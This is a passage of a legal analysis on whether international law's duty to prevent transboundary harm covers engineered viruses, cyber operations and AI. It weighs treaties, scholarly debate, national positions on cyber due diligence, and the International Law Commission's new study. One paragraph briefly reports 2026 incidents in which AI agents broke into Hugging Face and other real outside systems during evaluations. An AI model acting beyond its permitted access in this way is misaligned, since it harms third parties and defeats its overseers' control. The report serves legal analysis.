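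The Cartagena Protocol, an agreement under the Biodiversity Convention, goes further. Its parties must take appropriate measures to prevent modified organisms from crossing borders unintentionally, for instance by requiring a risk assessment before the first release. When a party learns of a release that may lead to such a crossing with significant adverse effects, it must notify the states that may be affected. The Protocol counts viruses as living organisms and applies whether or not the organism travels through air, water or soil. For an engineered virus, it therefore supports the proponents' view of the duty against the objection that harm must cross the border through a natural carrier.

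Its scope is narrow, covering organisms that may harm biological diversity, with human health only as a further consideration. A virus that infects only people may therefore fall outside it, although one that also spreads among birds or bats is more likely to be covered. The definition of a modified organism also depends on the use of modern techniques such as genetic engineering, so it may not include a virus that researchers make more transmissible only by passing it repeatedly through laboratory animals. Such a virus could be just as dangerous, and the general duty would fill this gap.

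### AI and national security

The convention on AI drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, is also open to other countries. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security, and the convention excludes matters of national defence entirely. A critic could conclude that the states involved wanted to keep the most powerful systems free of international law.

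The text supports the opposite conclusion for national security, because it exempts these activities on the understanding that they will comply with applicable international law. The clause does not create a duty to prevent, but if that duty already applies to AI, a state remains bound by it when it uses the exemption. The exclusion of defence has no such proviso, but leaving a subject out of a treaty does not affect other law that applies to it.

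The convention also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This matters more for catastrophic risk than the security exemption, since proponents want governments to act before a dangerous system exists. Where the convention applies, parties must identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights. That overlaps with the duty to prevent, because an accident that kills people affects their right to life. But the convention is not designed around harm in other countries, and it has no procedures for notifying and consulting those countries.

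### Treaty compliance as evidence of diligence

An objector who cannot show that treaties displace the general duty can argue instead that complying with them satisfies it. The United States took this position on climate change, writing that any customary obligations were "at most, quite general" and that states would meet them by carrying out the climate treaties. It reasoned that due diligence means taking appropriate measures, and that an approach almost every state has chosen must count as appropriate. It compared this with the 1996 opinion, where the law of war determined what "arbitrary" meant. At the hearings, according to Columbia Law School, Kenya complained of attempts "to smuggle the lex specialis argument through the back door". The complaint is understandable, because under the American argument the general duty survives but requires nothing more of a state that obeys its treaties.

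The Court accepted part of the argument when it said that full compliance with the climate treaties suggests substantial compliance with customary law. But it limited this to "the present stage", and added that complying with the treaties does not by itself fulfil a state's customary duties, because the two sets of obligations are independent and do not necessarily overlap.

Shrivastava acknowledges that the passage might seem to weaken the Court's rejection of *lex specialis*, and reads it as a presumption in favour of a state that complies with the treaties. The four judges who wrote the joint declaration thought the wording could mislead if taken alone, and insisted that the climate treaties are not the only measure of compliance with custom. The Court's two statements are consistent if compliance with the treaties is evidence of a state's diligence that another state may rebut.

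How strongly compliance with a treaty suggests compliance with the general duty depends on the treaty. The Court referred to compliance with the climate treaties "as interpreted by the Court", and it had interpreted them strictly. Each party's national plan must reflect its highest possible ambition, and the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A state that met these requirements would have done much to prevent the harm. The inference therefore relies on the climate treaties both addressing the risk in question and demanding a lot of states.

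The Non-Proliferation Treaty lacks the first feature for reactor accidents. Inspectors working under it check that nuclear material has not gone into weapons, but they do not check whether a reactor could explode. The Soviet Union was a party in 1986, and its compliance with the Treaty would have been no evidence about the design of the reactor at Chernobyl. Likewise, a laboratory that makes no weapons does not put its government in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, even if its air filters have failed. Compliance with these treaties is evidence of diligence against the spread of weapons and very little else.

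Compliance with the International Health Regulations is evidence of only one part of diligence. A government that reports an outbreak within a day has warned other states properly, but may still have failed to supervise the laboratory where the outbreak began. The Cartagena Protocol is the closest parallel to the climate treaties. If a government had a modified organism properly assessed, took measures to contain it and warned others when it escaped, a court could reasonably presume it had been diligent. Compliance with the AI convention is much weaker evidence, because a state can comply while doing nothing about exempt systems.

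Objectors have a better argument where states have considered a measure and rejected it. If almost all governments refuse to let international inspectors into biological laboratories, it is hard to say a reasonable government must admit them. But this argument applies only to measures that governments have considered. If a treaty does not mention ventilation standards, it does not follow that its parties thought them unnecessary.

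The Court also said that the customary duties to prevent harm and to cooperate provide a legal standard for deciding whether existing treaties still serve their purpose and whether states need further ones. This limits the American argument, because if a treaty can fall short of that standard, complying with the treaty cannot always be enough. The Court was discussing climate change and did not explain how a judge would find a treaty inadequate, but the same reasoning applies wherever the duties do, and most strongly to weak treaties.

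Just Security's *Climate-Vulnerable States Vindicated in the Hague* (2025) notes that a country that leaves the Paris Agreement remains bound by customary international law. In the Court's view, such a country may sometimes fulfil its customary obligations by cooperating as fully as a party would. If it does not cooperate to that extent, it has "the full burden" of showing that its policies comply with those obligations.

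The same reasoning could apply to the United States in biotechnology, since it never joined the Biodiversity Convention. The duty in Article 3 of that convention still binds the United States as customary law, and the practice of the many parties would help a court decide what diligence requires. But the Court could use the climate treaties in this way because almost every state had joined them. The Council of Europe's AI convention lacks such wide support, and a court could not fairly use it to measure the diligence of a country such as China, which took no part in drafting it.

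## The objection that states have not accepted such a duty

The duty to prevent binds states only as far as they have accepted it, even if no treaty displaces it. Judges have applied it to smelters, rivers and the climate, but their rulings are little evidence of what governments think they owe one another over viruses or computers. Nobody has asked governments whether they accept the duty for most catastrophic technologies. Cyber operations are the main exception. Diplomats at the UN have argued for more than a decade about whether a state must act against harmful operations that start on its territory or pass through it, and several dozen governments have published their views on the law.

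States' record on cyber operations is a useful test of the extension, because these operations, like advanced AI, came long after the early pollution cases. The record also bears directly on AI, since an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network uses the same cables as a human hacker. Jack Kenny (2023), a research fellow in international law in London, thinks states have rejected the duty. He concludes that they have no binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace, and that scholars who say otherwise are presenting the law as they want it to be (*lex ferenda*) as the law as it is (*lex lata*).

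### Due diligence needs a rule to attach to

Kenny starts from how lawyers use the word "diligently", which describes how someone does something. A state must therefore be diligent in some task, such as protecting an embassy or keeping its factories from polluting a river. A primary rule must specify what the state has to do or prevent, and due diligence then determines how hard it must try. To hold a state responsible for hackers on its territory, a lawyer has to find a primary rule that covers them.

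Kenny finds this pattern in the judgments of the ICJ. In *Corfu Channel* the primary rule, as he reads it, was the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a state's coastal waters peacefully. Albania had to warn the British ships of the mines because they had that right. In *Pulp Mills* the Court applied a river treaty and a customary rule about environmental damage. In 2005 the Court relied on treaties that bind an occupying power when it found that Uganda had failed to prevent abuses in Congolese territory under Ugandan occupation. Kenny adds that states suing one another have pleaded specific rules of this kind, never due diligence on its own.

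His best authority is the Court's 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the 1995 Srebrenica massacre. The Genocide Convention obliges its parties to prevent genocide, and the Court held that Serbia had failed to do so. But it also said that the content of a duty to prevent varies with the wording of the treaty and the acts in question, and that its decision did not "purport to establish a general jurisprudence" for all such duties. For example, the Court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, whereas Costa Rica was in breach for failing to assess a road that caused no proven harm.

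Kenny is right that due diligence needs a primary rule, but proponents of the extension already have one, the duty to prevent transboundary harm. They treat due diligence as the standard for meeting that duty, as the 2001 Articles do. They still have to show that the duty applies beyond the environment, which the genocide judgment does not decide. The Court did warn against copying the content of one duty into another. That warning is a real problem for anyone who wants to apply the Articles' requirements of prior authorisation and impact assessment to AI, but it does not rule out a general duty with fewer specific requirements.

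Kenny's reading of *Corfu Channel* is also narrower than the passage he quotes from it. The Court based Albania's obligation on considerations of humanity, on the freedom of maritime communication, and on every state's obligation not to let its territory be used knowingly for acts contrary to other states' rights. It listed the last of these separately, which suggests that it is a primary rule in its own right. Kenny relies on the statement that states owe one another due diligence "only in relation to established rights", and in one place he calls this the Court's conclusion, but the words come from a later scholar, Heathcote.

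The reference in *Corfu Channel* to other states' rights causes difficulty for AI. If an AI agent disables a hospital network abroad, the obvious right at stake is the other state's sovereignty over its territory. But governments disagree about whether sovereignty in cyberspace is a rule that can be broken or only a background principle. Kenny suggests that some avoid recognising it as a rule because they want to stay free to enter foreign systems themselves. A government that considers it only a principle could say that the agent had caused harm without violating any right, so *Corfu Channel* did not apply.

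Kenny also argues that if due diligence bound states in every field, a government that supervised its banks badly would be answerable to the whole world for a financial crisis, and a UN working group would not have needed to draft a new treaty on business and human rights. This is a good argument against an unlimited duty, but a weaker one against the duty in the 2001 Articles, which the Commission confined to significant harm through physical consequences in order to keep economic policy out. Anyone who loosens the physical requirement to cover harm done by software therefore needs another way to exclude economic policy.

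### What diplomats agreed at the UN

The second half of Kenny's case is about what states have said. From 2010, successive UN groups of governmental experts reported on how states should use information and communications technology. The most recent group had members from 25 states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council.

In their 2013 report, the experts mentioned expectations about due diligence alongside points about the UN Charter and state responsibility. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026) traces how later groups separated binding international law from voluntary norms. The 2015 experts included among the voluntary norms a statement that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" involving information and communications technology.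 The General Assembly endorsed their report by consensus.

The 2021 experts kept it there and said that a state that knows of such an act, or that another state has notified of one in good faith, should take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and deal with it. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) points out that the experts did not expect states to monitor everything on their networks.

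A parallel working group, open to every state, also reported in 2021. An early draft mentioned due diligence, but delegations could not agree on wording, and the chair moved the reference to a separate summary of points too controversial for the main text. Kenny takes this as further proof that states do not consider themselves bound.

The expert groups agreed on the label "voluntary", while the open group reached no agreement. If some delegations in the open group wanted a binding duty and others wanted none, the gap in the text is evidence of a split rather than of a shared belief that no duty exists. Such a split is still enough to stop a new customary rule from forming.

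The split persisted in the UN working group (OEWG) that followed. According to Digital Watch, the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed at its last session in July 2025 that the draft contained so little on due diligence and other subjects. In its final report, the group reaffirmed that the earlier groups had recommended eleven "voluntary, non-binding norms". The due diligence norm therefore remained voluntary after more than a decade of talks, as it had been when the experts recommended it in 2015.

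Calling a norm voluntary does not by itself cancel an existing obligation. The experts of 2021 wrote that norms and existing international law "sit alongside each other", and their list of voluntary norms includes respect for human rights online, which treaties already require. A government could therefore consistently agree to the voluntary norm and believe that older law requires the same thing. However, some governments have explained what they meant, which weakens this argument. Britain said in June 2021 that because states had called the norm non-binding, there was not yet enough practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace.

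### The case for duties that already exist

The best-known statement of the opposing view is the second edition of the *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2017. Legal experts led by the American lawyer Michael Schmitt wrote it for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Tallinn, and it has no official status. The experts presented its Rule 6 as existing law. The rule requires a state to exercise due diligence to stop others from using its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its control, for operations that affect the rights of other states and have serious adverse consequences for them.

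They treated due diligence as a general principle of international law, quoted *Corfu Channel* as its classic formulation, and applied it to the new setting of cyberspace, rather than deriving the rule from state practice there. They acknowledged that most of that practice is secret and that governments had said little in public about the law, which made rules specific to cyber operations hard to identify.

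Kenny objects that this bypasses the need for *opinio juris*. Lawyers dispute whether general principles can arise within international law itself, separately from custom, and some members of the International Law Commission worry that such principles would become an easy substitute for custom. Kenny also points out that the experts on the 2013 first edition disagreed about due diligence, and that Schmitt wrote in 2015 of considerable opposition to it among states. Two years later the second edition stated the rule with confidence, although governments' positions had hardly changed.

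The chronology is awkward for the *Manual*, but Kenny infers too much from it. He writes that by urging states to recognise a duty, these authors showed that it did not exist. People who believe that an obligation already binds governments often urge them to acknowledge it, as campaigners against torture do.

A more careful version comes from Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, who think that the whole debate has gone wrong by asking whether states have adopted a rule with that name. They agree with Kenny that due diligence is a standard of conduct which varies from one obligation to another. They ask what obligations states already have to protect others from harm, and argue that all of international law applies to cyberspace by default unless a rule excludes it. On that basis, they find a "patchwork" of four kinds of duty:

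- the *Corfu Channel* duty not to let one's territory be used knowingly for acts contrary to other states' rights;
- the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, even from lawful activities;
- the duty to protect human rights within one's jurisdiction;
- duties under the law of armed conflict to ensure that others respect it and to take precautions against the effects of attacks.

Suppose criminals in one state use a network of hijacked computers to shut down hospitals in another. The *Corfu Channel* duty would require the first government to act once it knew about the attack. The duty to prevent transboundary harm might require more, because under the 2001 Articles a state must look for foreseeable dangers. Human rights law would protect patients at home, but would protect patients abroad only if a court extended jurisdiction to them. The law of armed conflict would apply only in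 a war. A peacetime accident with a company's AI system would fall mainly under the two general duties.

Kenny replies that the patchwork repeats the old argument in separate parts. He argues that human rights law and the law of armed conflict are separate primary rules, and that their existence does not show that the other two rules apply to cyberspace. He says those two depend on a misreading of *Corfu Channel* and on stretching a rule that developed in environmental law. He also quotes Coco and de Souza Dias as answering "Perhaps" when they ask whether a general principle of due diligence exists.

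That answer weakens their argument less than he thinks, because the argument does not need such a principle. Each part of the patchwork is a primary rule, which is what Kenny had demanded. He disagrees with them about how wide the two general rules are, and his criticism is stronger on that point.

Coco and de Souza Dias say that state practice supports their claim. In April 2020, for instance, after attacks that exploited the pandemic, the EU called on every country to exercise due diligence against people launching malicious operations from its territory, "consistent with international law". Kenny answers, fairly, that the EU did not say the law required this and could not speak for other states. Coco and de Souza Dias also mention a statement in which more than 130 scholars and practitioners accepted that states must prevent such attacks on health care. The statement is good evidence of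 professional opinion, but it does not create customary law because the signatories were acting in their own names.

### Counting the national positions

According to The Republic of Agora (2025), only 32 states had published their views on how international law applies to cyberspace by March 2025. From statements on due diligence up to 2023, Kenny lists fourteen states that may support a binding duty. Finland, which published its position in 2020, belongs with them. Kenny also names five states that deny or doubt the duty. A sixth is Canada, which CCDCOE, the research centre behind the *Tallinn Manual*, lists in *Due diligence* among the states that call the duty voluntary.

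| View of a binding duty in cyberspace | States and year of statement |
|---|---|
| In favour (13) | Netherlands (2019); Czech Republic, Finland (2020); Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Romania, Switzerland (2021); Sweden (2022); Costa Rica, Ireland (2023) |
| Leaning in favour (2) | Japan (2021), in ambiguous terms; Denmark (2023), which expects the duty to develop over time |
| Voluntary, or not established (6) | Argentina, Israel, New Zealand (2020); United Kingdom, United States (2021); Canada (2022) |
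| Unclear (5) | Australia (2020); China, Russia, Singapore (2021); Poland (2022) |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Other lawyers count Poland as a supporter. Kenny lists China among the states that used non-mandatory language, but he quotes it as saying that no state "shall" knowingly allow its territory to be used for activities that undermine national security or interests, and "shall" is the usual word for an obligation. Russia discussed how international law should come to apply to cyberspace more than the duty itself, questioning whether it applies automatically and proposing a treaty.

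The totals have also changed since 2023. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* notes that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published positions in 2025 that discuss due diligence. ComplexDiscovery reports that by early 2026, 17 NATO members had national positions on international law in cyberspace, while ten more were covered only by a declaration the EU adopted for its members in November 2024. A full count must include that declaration and the African Union's common position of the same year.

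Supporters outnumber opponents in the table by more than two to one, but thirteen of the fifteen states that support the duty or lean that way are European, and the fifteen together make up only about 8% of the UN's members. They also disagree about what the duty involves, including how much a government must know and how serious the harm must be. For a new customary rule, the ICJ has required practice that is extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects, and fifteen states fall far short of that.

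Kenny adds that the states with the most advanced cyber capabilities do not recognise the duty. Their position matters, but a state can be specially affected without having such capabilities. A country with few hackers and badly protected hospitals has at least as strong an interest in the rule. The same dispute would arise over AI, between the few states that host leading developers and the many that would suffer from an accident.

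The United States said that it had not identified the practice and *opinio juris* needed for a general obligation, and Argentina said that international law contained no such obligation for cybersecurity. New Zealand took the narrower position that it was "not yet convinced" that a duty specific to cyberspace had crystallised. It thought that any such duty should apply only when a government actually knows of the malicious activity, not when it merely ought to know. Coco and de Souza Dias could accept that no specific duty has formed, since they rely on older and broader ones. But Israel also objected to applying older rules to cyberspace, warning against the use there of "rules that emerged in a different, distinct context".

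Whether states have accepted a duty depends on their conduct as well as their statements. Kenny knows of no case in which a government acted against a cyber operation because it thought the duty required it to. National emergency response teams exchange warnings and help one another, but Israel describes this as voluntary cooperation. Several governments openly conduct operations inside foreign networks, including the United States, which calls its policy "defend forward". Kenny points out that France and the Netherlands do so too, although both endorse a binding duty.

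Most of those cyber operations are small, and a state can believe that it may disrupt a criminal's server abroad and also that it must not let its own territory become the source of a disaster. The operations are therefore good evidence against a rule forbidding all cyber harm, but rather weak evidence about whether states accept a duty to prevent catastrophes.

States may have resisted such a duty in cyberspace because, as Schmitt wrote in 2015, they were torn between restricting others and keeping their own freedom to operate. That reluctance may not carry over to laboratories, since governments have no comparable interest in being free to let viruses escape. They may still resist a duty covering AI because they want to keep their freedom to develop powerful systems quickly.

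### Whether each technology needs its own practice

Both sides agree that states have produced little practice specific to cyberspace. Kenny takes this to mean that the duty does not apply there, because applying it would require evidence that states have extended it to cyberspace. Coco and de Souza Dias hold that the duty applies unless there is evidence that states have excluded cyberspace from it.

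One argument for the default approach is that general rules routinely govern things that did not exist when states accepted them. In its 1996 opinion, the ICJ held that the law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons, although states had established most of its principles before anyone built one. The Court did not look for state practice specific to those weapons first. In the climate case, it applied the existing environmental duty despite Canada's objection that there was too little practice. In its 2018 work on identifying custom, the International Law Commission also accepted some deduction from general rules, provided the general rule itself rests on accepted practice.

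The UN experts similarly agreed, in general terms, that international law applies to cyberspace. Kenny notes that they also referred to the technology's "unique attributes" and thought that states might need to develop further norms, or even further binding obligations. But existing law can still apply to a field that needs new rules. Aviation needed a great deal of new law, but existing laws against theft still applied to aeroplanes.

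The default approach works only when new cases fall within a rule's terms, and the terms of a customary rule depend on what states have accepted. The law of armed conflict already covered weapons in general. The environmental duty already covered harm to the environment, so the Court only had to decide that the climate was part of the environment. The dispute over cyber operations is about whether the underlying rule covers harm to other states in general or only harm to their environment. Saying that general rules apply to new facts does not settle this dispute, because it assumes the wider version of the rule.

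In the debate over cyber operations, several governments said they needed separate proof that the duty applied to hackers, and even supporters such as the Netherlands acknowledged that not all countries agreed. If most governments had always understood the duty to cover any serious harm from another state's territory, few of them should have found this application controversial. Their doubts do not show that the wide rule never existed, since governments have their own reasons for denying inconvenient law, but the disagreement makes it hard to call the rule well settled.

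Even a proponent who shows that the duty exists must still establish what it requires, and Kenny's objection is stronger on that point. He argues that the more specific a requirement is, the less plausible it is to deduce it from a general principle without the consent of states. One might deduce that a government must act once it knows that a machine on its territory is attacking foreign hospitals, but it is much harder to deduce that the government must have every large AI model assessed before its developer trains it.

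The voluntary norm does little to support the extension, because the experts expected a state to respond once it learned of a wrongful act. The extension concerns what a government does before an accident, while the dangerous system is still in development and nobody has anything to report. None of the cyber positions that require knowledge of an attack in progress would oblige a government to license AI developers. To argue for that obligation, a proponent has to rely on the duty as the Commission set it out in 2001, with its objective test of foreseeable risk.

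These difficulties affect biology less. Some governments rejected a duty of due diligence in cyberspace after long debate, but governments have never debated and rejected such a duty for laboratory leaks. Many accepted overlapping obligations when they joined the Cartagena Protocol. In 2025 they also adopted the text of the Pandemic Agreement, which addresses laboratory accidents but does not bind them yet. A critic can say that state practice on laboratories is thin, but cannot point to an agreed UN text that describes careful supervision of laboratories as voluntary.

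### The International Law Commission's new project

The International Law Commission is now studying whether a general duty of due diligence exists. A working group recommended the topic in 2024, and the topic's syllabus describes due diligence as relevant to new fields such as space law, global health and the development of AI. In May 2025 the Commission took up the topic and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, as Special Rapporteur. The Commission's guide *Due diligence in international law*, last updated in May 2026, lists her first report and gives the outcome as "work in progress".

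Ridings disagrees with Kenny's first step. In *Due Diligence in International Law*, Ridings (2025) told the Council of Europe's legal advisers in September 2025 that due diligence seems to exist both as a standard attached to other rules and as "a standalone source of primary legal obligations", distinct from the duty to prevent environmental harm. She thought that the Court had apparently treated it as a specific duty in *Corfu Channel*, and that many states had revived it as such in their positions on cyberspace. So she counts these states' statements, which Kenny dismisses as products of academic influence, as practice in favour of the general duty.

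She was describing her initial survey, not a conclusion of the Commission, and she left open the hardest question, which is what rights trigger a duty not to harm the rights of other states. In a February 2026 lecture, summarised by the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, she also considered whether the climate opinion had made possible a general obligation not to harm other states' rights and interests, or had kept due diligence as a standard attached to particular rules.

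Her colleagues discussed the first report in July 2026. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) warned the Commission against using environmental law as a template simply because it offers the most detailed practice. He wanted the Commission to first compare different fields and work out which elements states could transfer between them without distortion. He recalled that the International Law Association had attempted a similar study but stopped because it had no workable method.

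Oyarzábal also proposed separating three ideas that lawyers often mix. The no-harm rule would be the broad foundation, the prevention principle would be its more detailed form in environmental law, and due diligence would be the standard for judging compliance. If the Commission adopted this, proponents of the extension would gain a general rule, but it would have much less content outside environmental law, because impact assessment and the threshold of significant harm would belong to the environmental branch. He also allowed that the Commission might find no general rule at all.

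The Commission's study weakens confident claims on both sides. Kenny wrote that the case law "clearly determines" that no standalone duty exists, but the person now leading the study thinks one seems to exist. Proponents cannot call the general duty settled either, because the Commission has only begun to examine its legal character.

### Claims that states did not bring

COVID-19 gave governments an obvious occasion to invoke the duty, but no state is known to have brought a case against China before an international court over the pandemic. Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of the virus in April 2020, and US President Trump told the UN General Assembly that September that the world must hold China accountable for letting infected people fly abroad. Trump blamed another state for failing to contain a danger on its territory, which is close to the reasoning behind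 the duty, but he did not make a legal claim.

The lawsuits that did go ahead were in domestic courts. Missouri sued China over COVID-19 in an American court in 2020. Appeal judges held that China's immunity as a foreign state barred most of the claims, including those about letting the virus spread. They allowed only a claim about hoarding protective equipment, on which Missouri won a default judgment of about $24 billion in 2025. The case is not evidence that the United States thought China had broken the duty to prevent transboundary harm, because Missouri is not a state under international law and the successful claim was about commercial conduct.

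The AI incidents of 2026 raise the same question for software. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an August account by the evaluation group METR. Anthropic disclosed in the following weeks that its own models had entered real outside systems in four tests. The most prominent official response was again domestic. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This resembles a due diligence argument, but it concerns what a company owes under domestic law, not what the United States owes other countries. It is not established that any government invoked the international duty.

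If no state publicly protested the Hugging Face attack, that would prove little. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, so there may have been no injured foreign state with an obvious reason to complain. Nobody is known to have died, and financial or data losses might not count as harm under the 2001 Articles. A government might also have protested in private, as governments often do. An attack that shut down hospitals in another country would be a much better test of whether states accept such a duty.

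The COVID-19 pandemic was harmful enough to support a legal claim, but governments had reasons not to sue China whether or not they believed it had broken the law. China has not accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, the origin of the virus was in dispute, and many countries depended on China for trade and medical supplies. A government might also have feared that the next pandemic would start on its own territory.

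In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl reactor drifted across much of Europe, but no state brought an international claim against the Soviet Union. Even Young's criteria cover this kind of harm, since it was carried by air from a known site. Some lawyers took the lack of claims as a sign that the duty was weaker than its supporters believed, but in 1996 the ICJ declared that the duty was part of general international law. The lack of claims over COVID-19 therefore does not prove that no duty covers laboratories, because the same inference would have been wrong about reactors.

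Silence can also count in favour of a rule. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as law, if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. HaystackID's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE publish cyber law handbook guiding nation states* reports that a 2025 handbook for governments similarly warns that others may sometimes interpret silence as acquiescence. Officials seem to take the risk seriously. In a presentation to the Council of Europe, a co-author of the handbook said that governments writing their positions worried that non-state actors or richer countries would otherwise fill the gaps.

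Roughly 160 states had no published position in early 2025, but their silence does not show that they acquiesced in the duty that the Netherlands and others asserted. They were also silent when Britain and the United States said that the duty was not established, and they cannot have accepted both views. Many of them probably lacked the lawyers to write a position, or preferred not to commit themselves.

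Domestic safety rules are ambiguous in a similar way. Many governments license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and some test AI models before release. Kenny points out that states often take precautions as a matter of policy, without the *opinio juris* that custom requires. A government that inspects a laboratory to protect its own citizens may never have considered what it owes to people in other countries. The practice becomes evidence for the duty when officials say that international law requires it, for instance when they give a neighbouring government that reason for closing a laboratory.

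## The objection from sovereignty and scientific freedom

A government may accept a general duty to prevent transboundary harm and still object to applying it to research and new industries, because other states could then question decisions it regards as its own. This objection combines three claims that need separate answers. The first is that each state decides what research and industry it permits. The second is that human rights law protects freedom of research, including against the researcher's own government. The third is that a broad duty would burden states that are catching up in technology and give powerful states a pretext for supervising or coercing them.

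### A right and a responsibility in one sentence

Under Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, which a UN conference on the environment adopted in 1972, states have "the sovereign right to exploit their own resources" according to their own environmental policies. The same sentence requires them to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction. Handl (2012), in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment (Stockholm Declaration)*, describes the right and the responsibility as balancing each other, but reports that some countries at Stockholm questioned whether the responsibility was customary law.

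Brazil tried to remove the words that tie the sovereign right to the UN Charter and international law, but the drafters kept them. The United States stated for the record that nothing in the principle diminished a state's obligation to prevent environmental damage. Twenty years later, states repeated the sentence in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. They widened the right to cover "environmental and developmental policies" and left the responsibility unchanged.

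An objector therefore cannot rely on the right in the first half of Principle 21 and ignore the responsibility in the second. But the responsibility gives proponents of the extension little support. The right is about natural resources and the responsibility is about the environment, and neither half mentions laboratory viruses or software.

The sovereignty claim has better support in the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, which concerned a collision between a French ship and a Turkish one. The ICJ's predecessor held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. A government could argue that it is free to license any research that no rule forbids, and that its critics have to prove the rule exists. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it adds little to the objection that states have not accepted the duty, because states that have accepted it have already limited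 their own freedom, and if they have not, the extension fails regardless of sovereignty.

Proponents reply that the duty follows from sovereignty itself. Foster (2024), in *Due Regard for Future Generations?*, calls the no-harm rule a corollary of sovereignty. She cites the 1928 *Island of Palmas* arbitration, which treated the duty to protect other states' rights within a territory as following from sovereignty over it. Foreign inspectors need the local government's permission to enter a laboratory, so other countries have to rely on that government to supervise it. Those countries are sovereign too, and if a virus escapes and forces one of them to close its schools and factories, a decision it had no part in has overridden its own policies.

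Jahn and Suchantke write in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* that states are no longer simply free to emit greenhouse gases and must justify their emissions under international law. They welcome this and describe sovereignty as a kind of trusteeship over a climate that all states share. A critic of extending the law to catastrophic technologies could read the same account as a warning of how far judges may go. But trusteeship is hard to apply to a laboratory or a data centre, which stands on one state's territory and uses up nothing that states hold in common. The demand for justification is easier to apply, since people endangered by a project have a reason to ask why it is going ahead.

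The usual reply to the sovereignty claim is that the duty requires reasonable care and bans no activity. But if no precaution can reduce an experiment's risk to a reasonable level, reasonable care may require the government to refuse permission, which for the applicant amounts to a ban. Under Article 6 of the 2001 Articles, a state should also withdraw an authorisation, where necessary, if the operator does not keep to its terms.

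### What the right to science protects

In Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, the parties recognise everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and undertake to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Most states have joined, including China. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so American researchers cannot invoke it against their own government and have to rely on the US Constitution.

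The fullest official guide to Article 15 is the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020). The Committee consists of independent experts who monitor the treaty, and its comments are influential but not binding. The Committee reads freedom of research as including protection from undue influence and the freedom to define aims and methods, cooperate with colleagues abroad and share data, but it says this freedom is not absolute.

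Under Article 4 of the Covenant, a limit on the right must have a basis in law, promote "the general welfare in a democratic society" and be compatible with the nature of the right. The Committee infers that the limit must also be proportionate, meaning that the government must choose the measure that restricts rights least among those that could reasonably achieve the aim, and that the burden must not outweigh the benefit.

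Limits on how scientists work are easier to justify than limits on what they study. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts that states may need to restrict the research process, particularly to protect human subjects, but it imposes "a strict burden of justification" on any limit on the content of research. In principle, scientists also have a right to publish their results, and restrictions on publishing must satisfy Article 4.

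The Committee is similarly wary of the precautionary principle. It applies the principle more readily to the uses of science than to research itself, where it calls the principle "sometimes controversial", and it does not want precaution to prevent beneficial progress. But it also says that research can endanger health, and that states should prevent or reduce such risks through careful precaution. In controversial cases, it wants governments to make the risks public so that society can decide whether to accept them. This procedure is sensible when the risk is confined to one country. If the research endangers other countries, their people have no part in that decision, but notice and consultation under the duty to prevent would give their governments at least some chance to object.

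UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, relies more on researchers to raise the alarm. In November 2017, its member states adopted the non-binding *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018). In it, governments recognise that discoveries may "entail certain dangers" and that they need policies to avoid them. Researchers may withdraw from work that undermines human welfare or is "dual use", meaning it has both peaceful and harmful applications, and they have a right and a responsibility to report their concerns. Laboratory managers should enforce safety standards and act on warnings of new hazards. Any restrictions on publishing should be "strictly minimized", with a clear procedure for appeal.

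Both documents assume that governments will supervise dangerous research, so a licensing system does not in itself violate scientific freedom. Neither was written to settle what states owe one another, however. In Article 4, the "general welfare in a democratic society" most naturally means the welfare of the society that imposes the limit. If an experiment endangered only foreigners, a scientist could argue that restricting it did not serve that purpose. A contagious virus does not raise this problem, because it also threatens the researcher's own country.

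Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 15 gives people a right to protection from the harmful effects of science. EJIL: Talk!'s *Is there a Right to be Protected from the Adverse Effects* observes that many commentators assume such a right, although the Committee's comment does not spell one out. Protection from harm may only be a ground for limiting scientific freedom. A government that ignores a dangerous laboratory may be violating the Covenant if people have a right to protection, whereas a ground for limits would allow the government to act without requiring it to.

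The post favours a mainly procedural right to informed public debate, transparent review and policies that take account of the science. Such a right would fit well with the assessment and notice that the duty to prevent requires. This is still a proposed reading of Article 15, and the post concedes that states and the Committee have produced little practice on the subject.

### The burden on states catching up

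A poor country that wants to study its own diseases may have only a few virologists, and any who become inspectors have less time for research. If the law required every country to at least match the safeguards of the richest, such a country might have to leave advanced work to foreign laboratories. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights criticises that division of labour in another context, saying that advising poor states to confine themselves to applied science widens the gap in knowledge and power between states.

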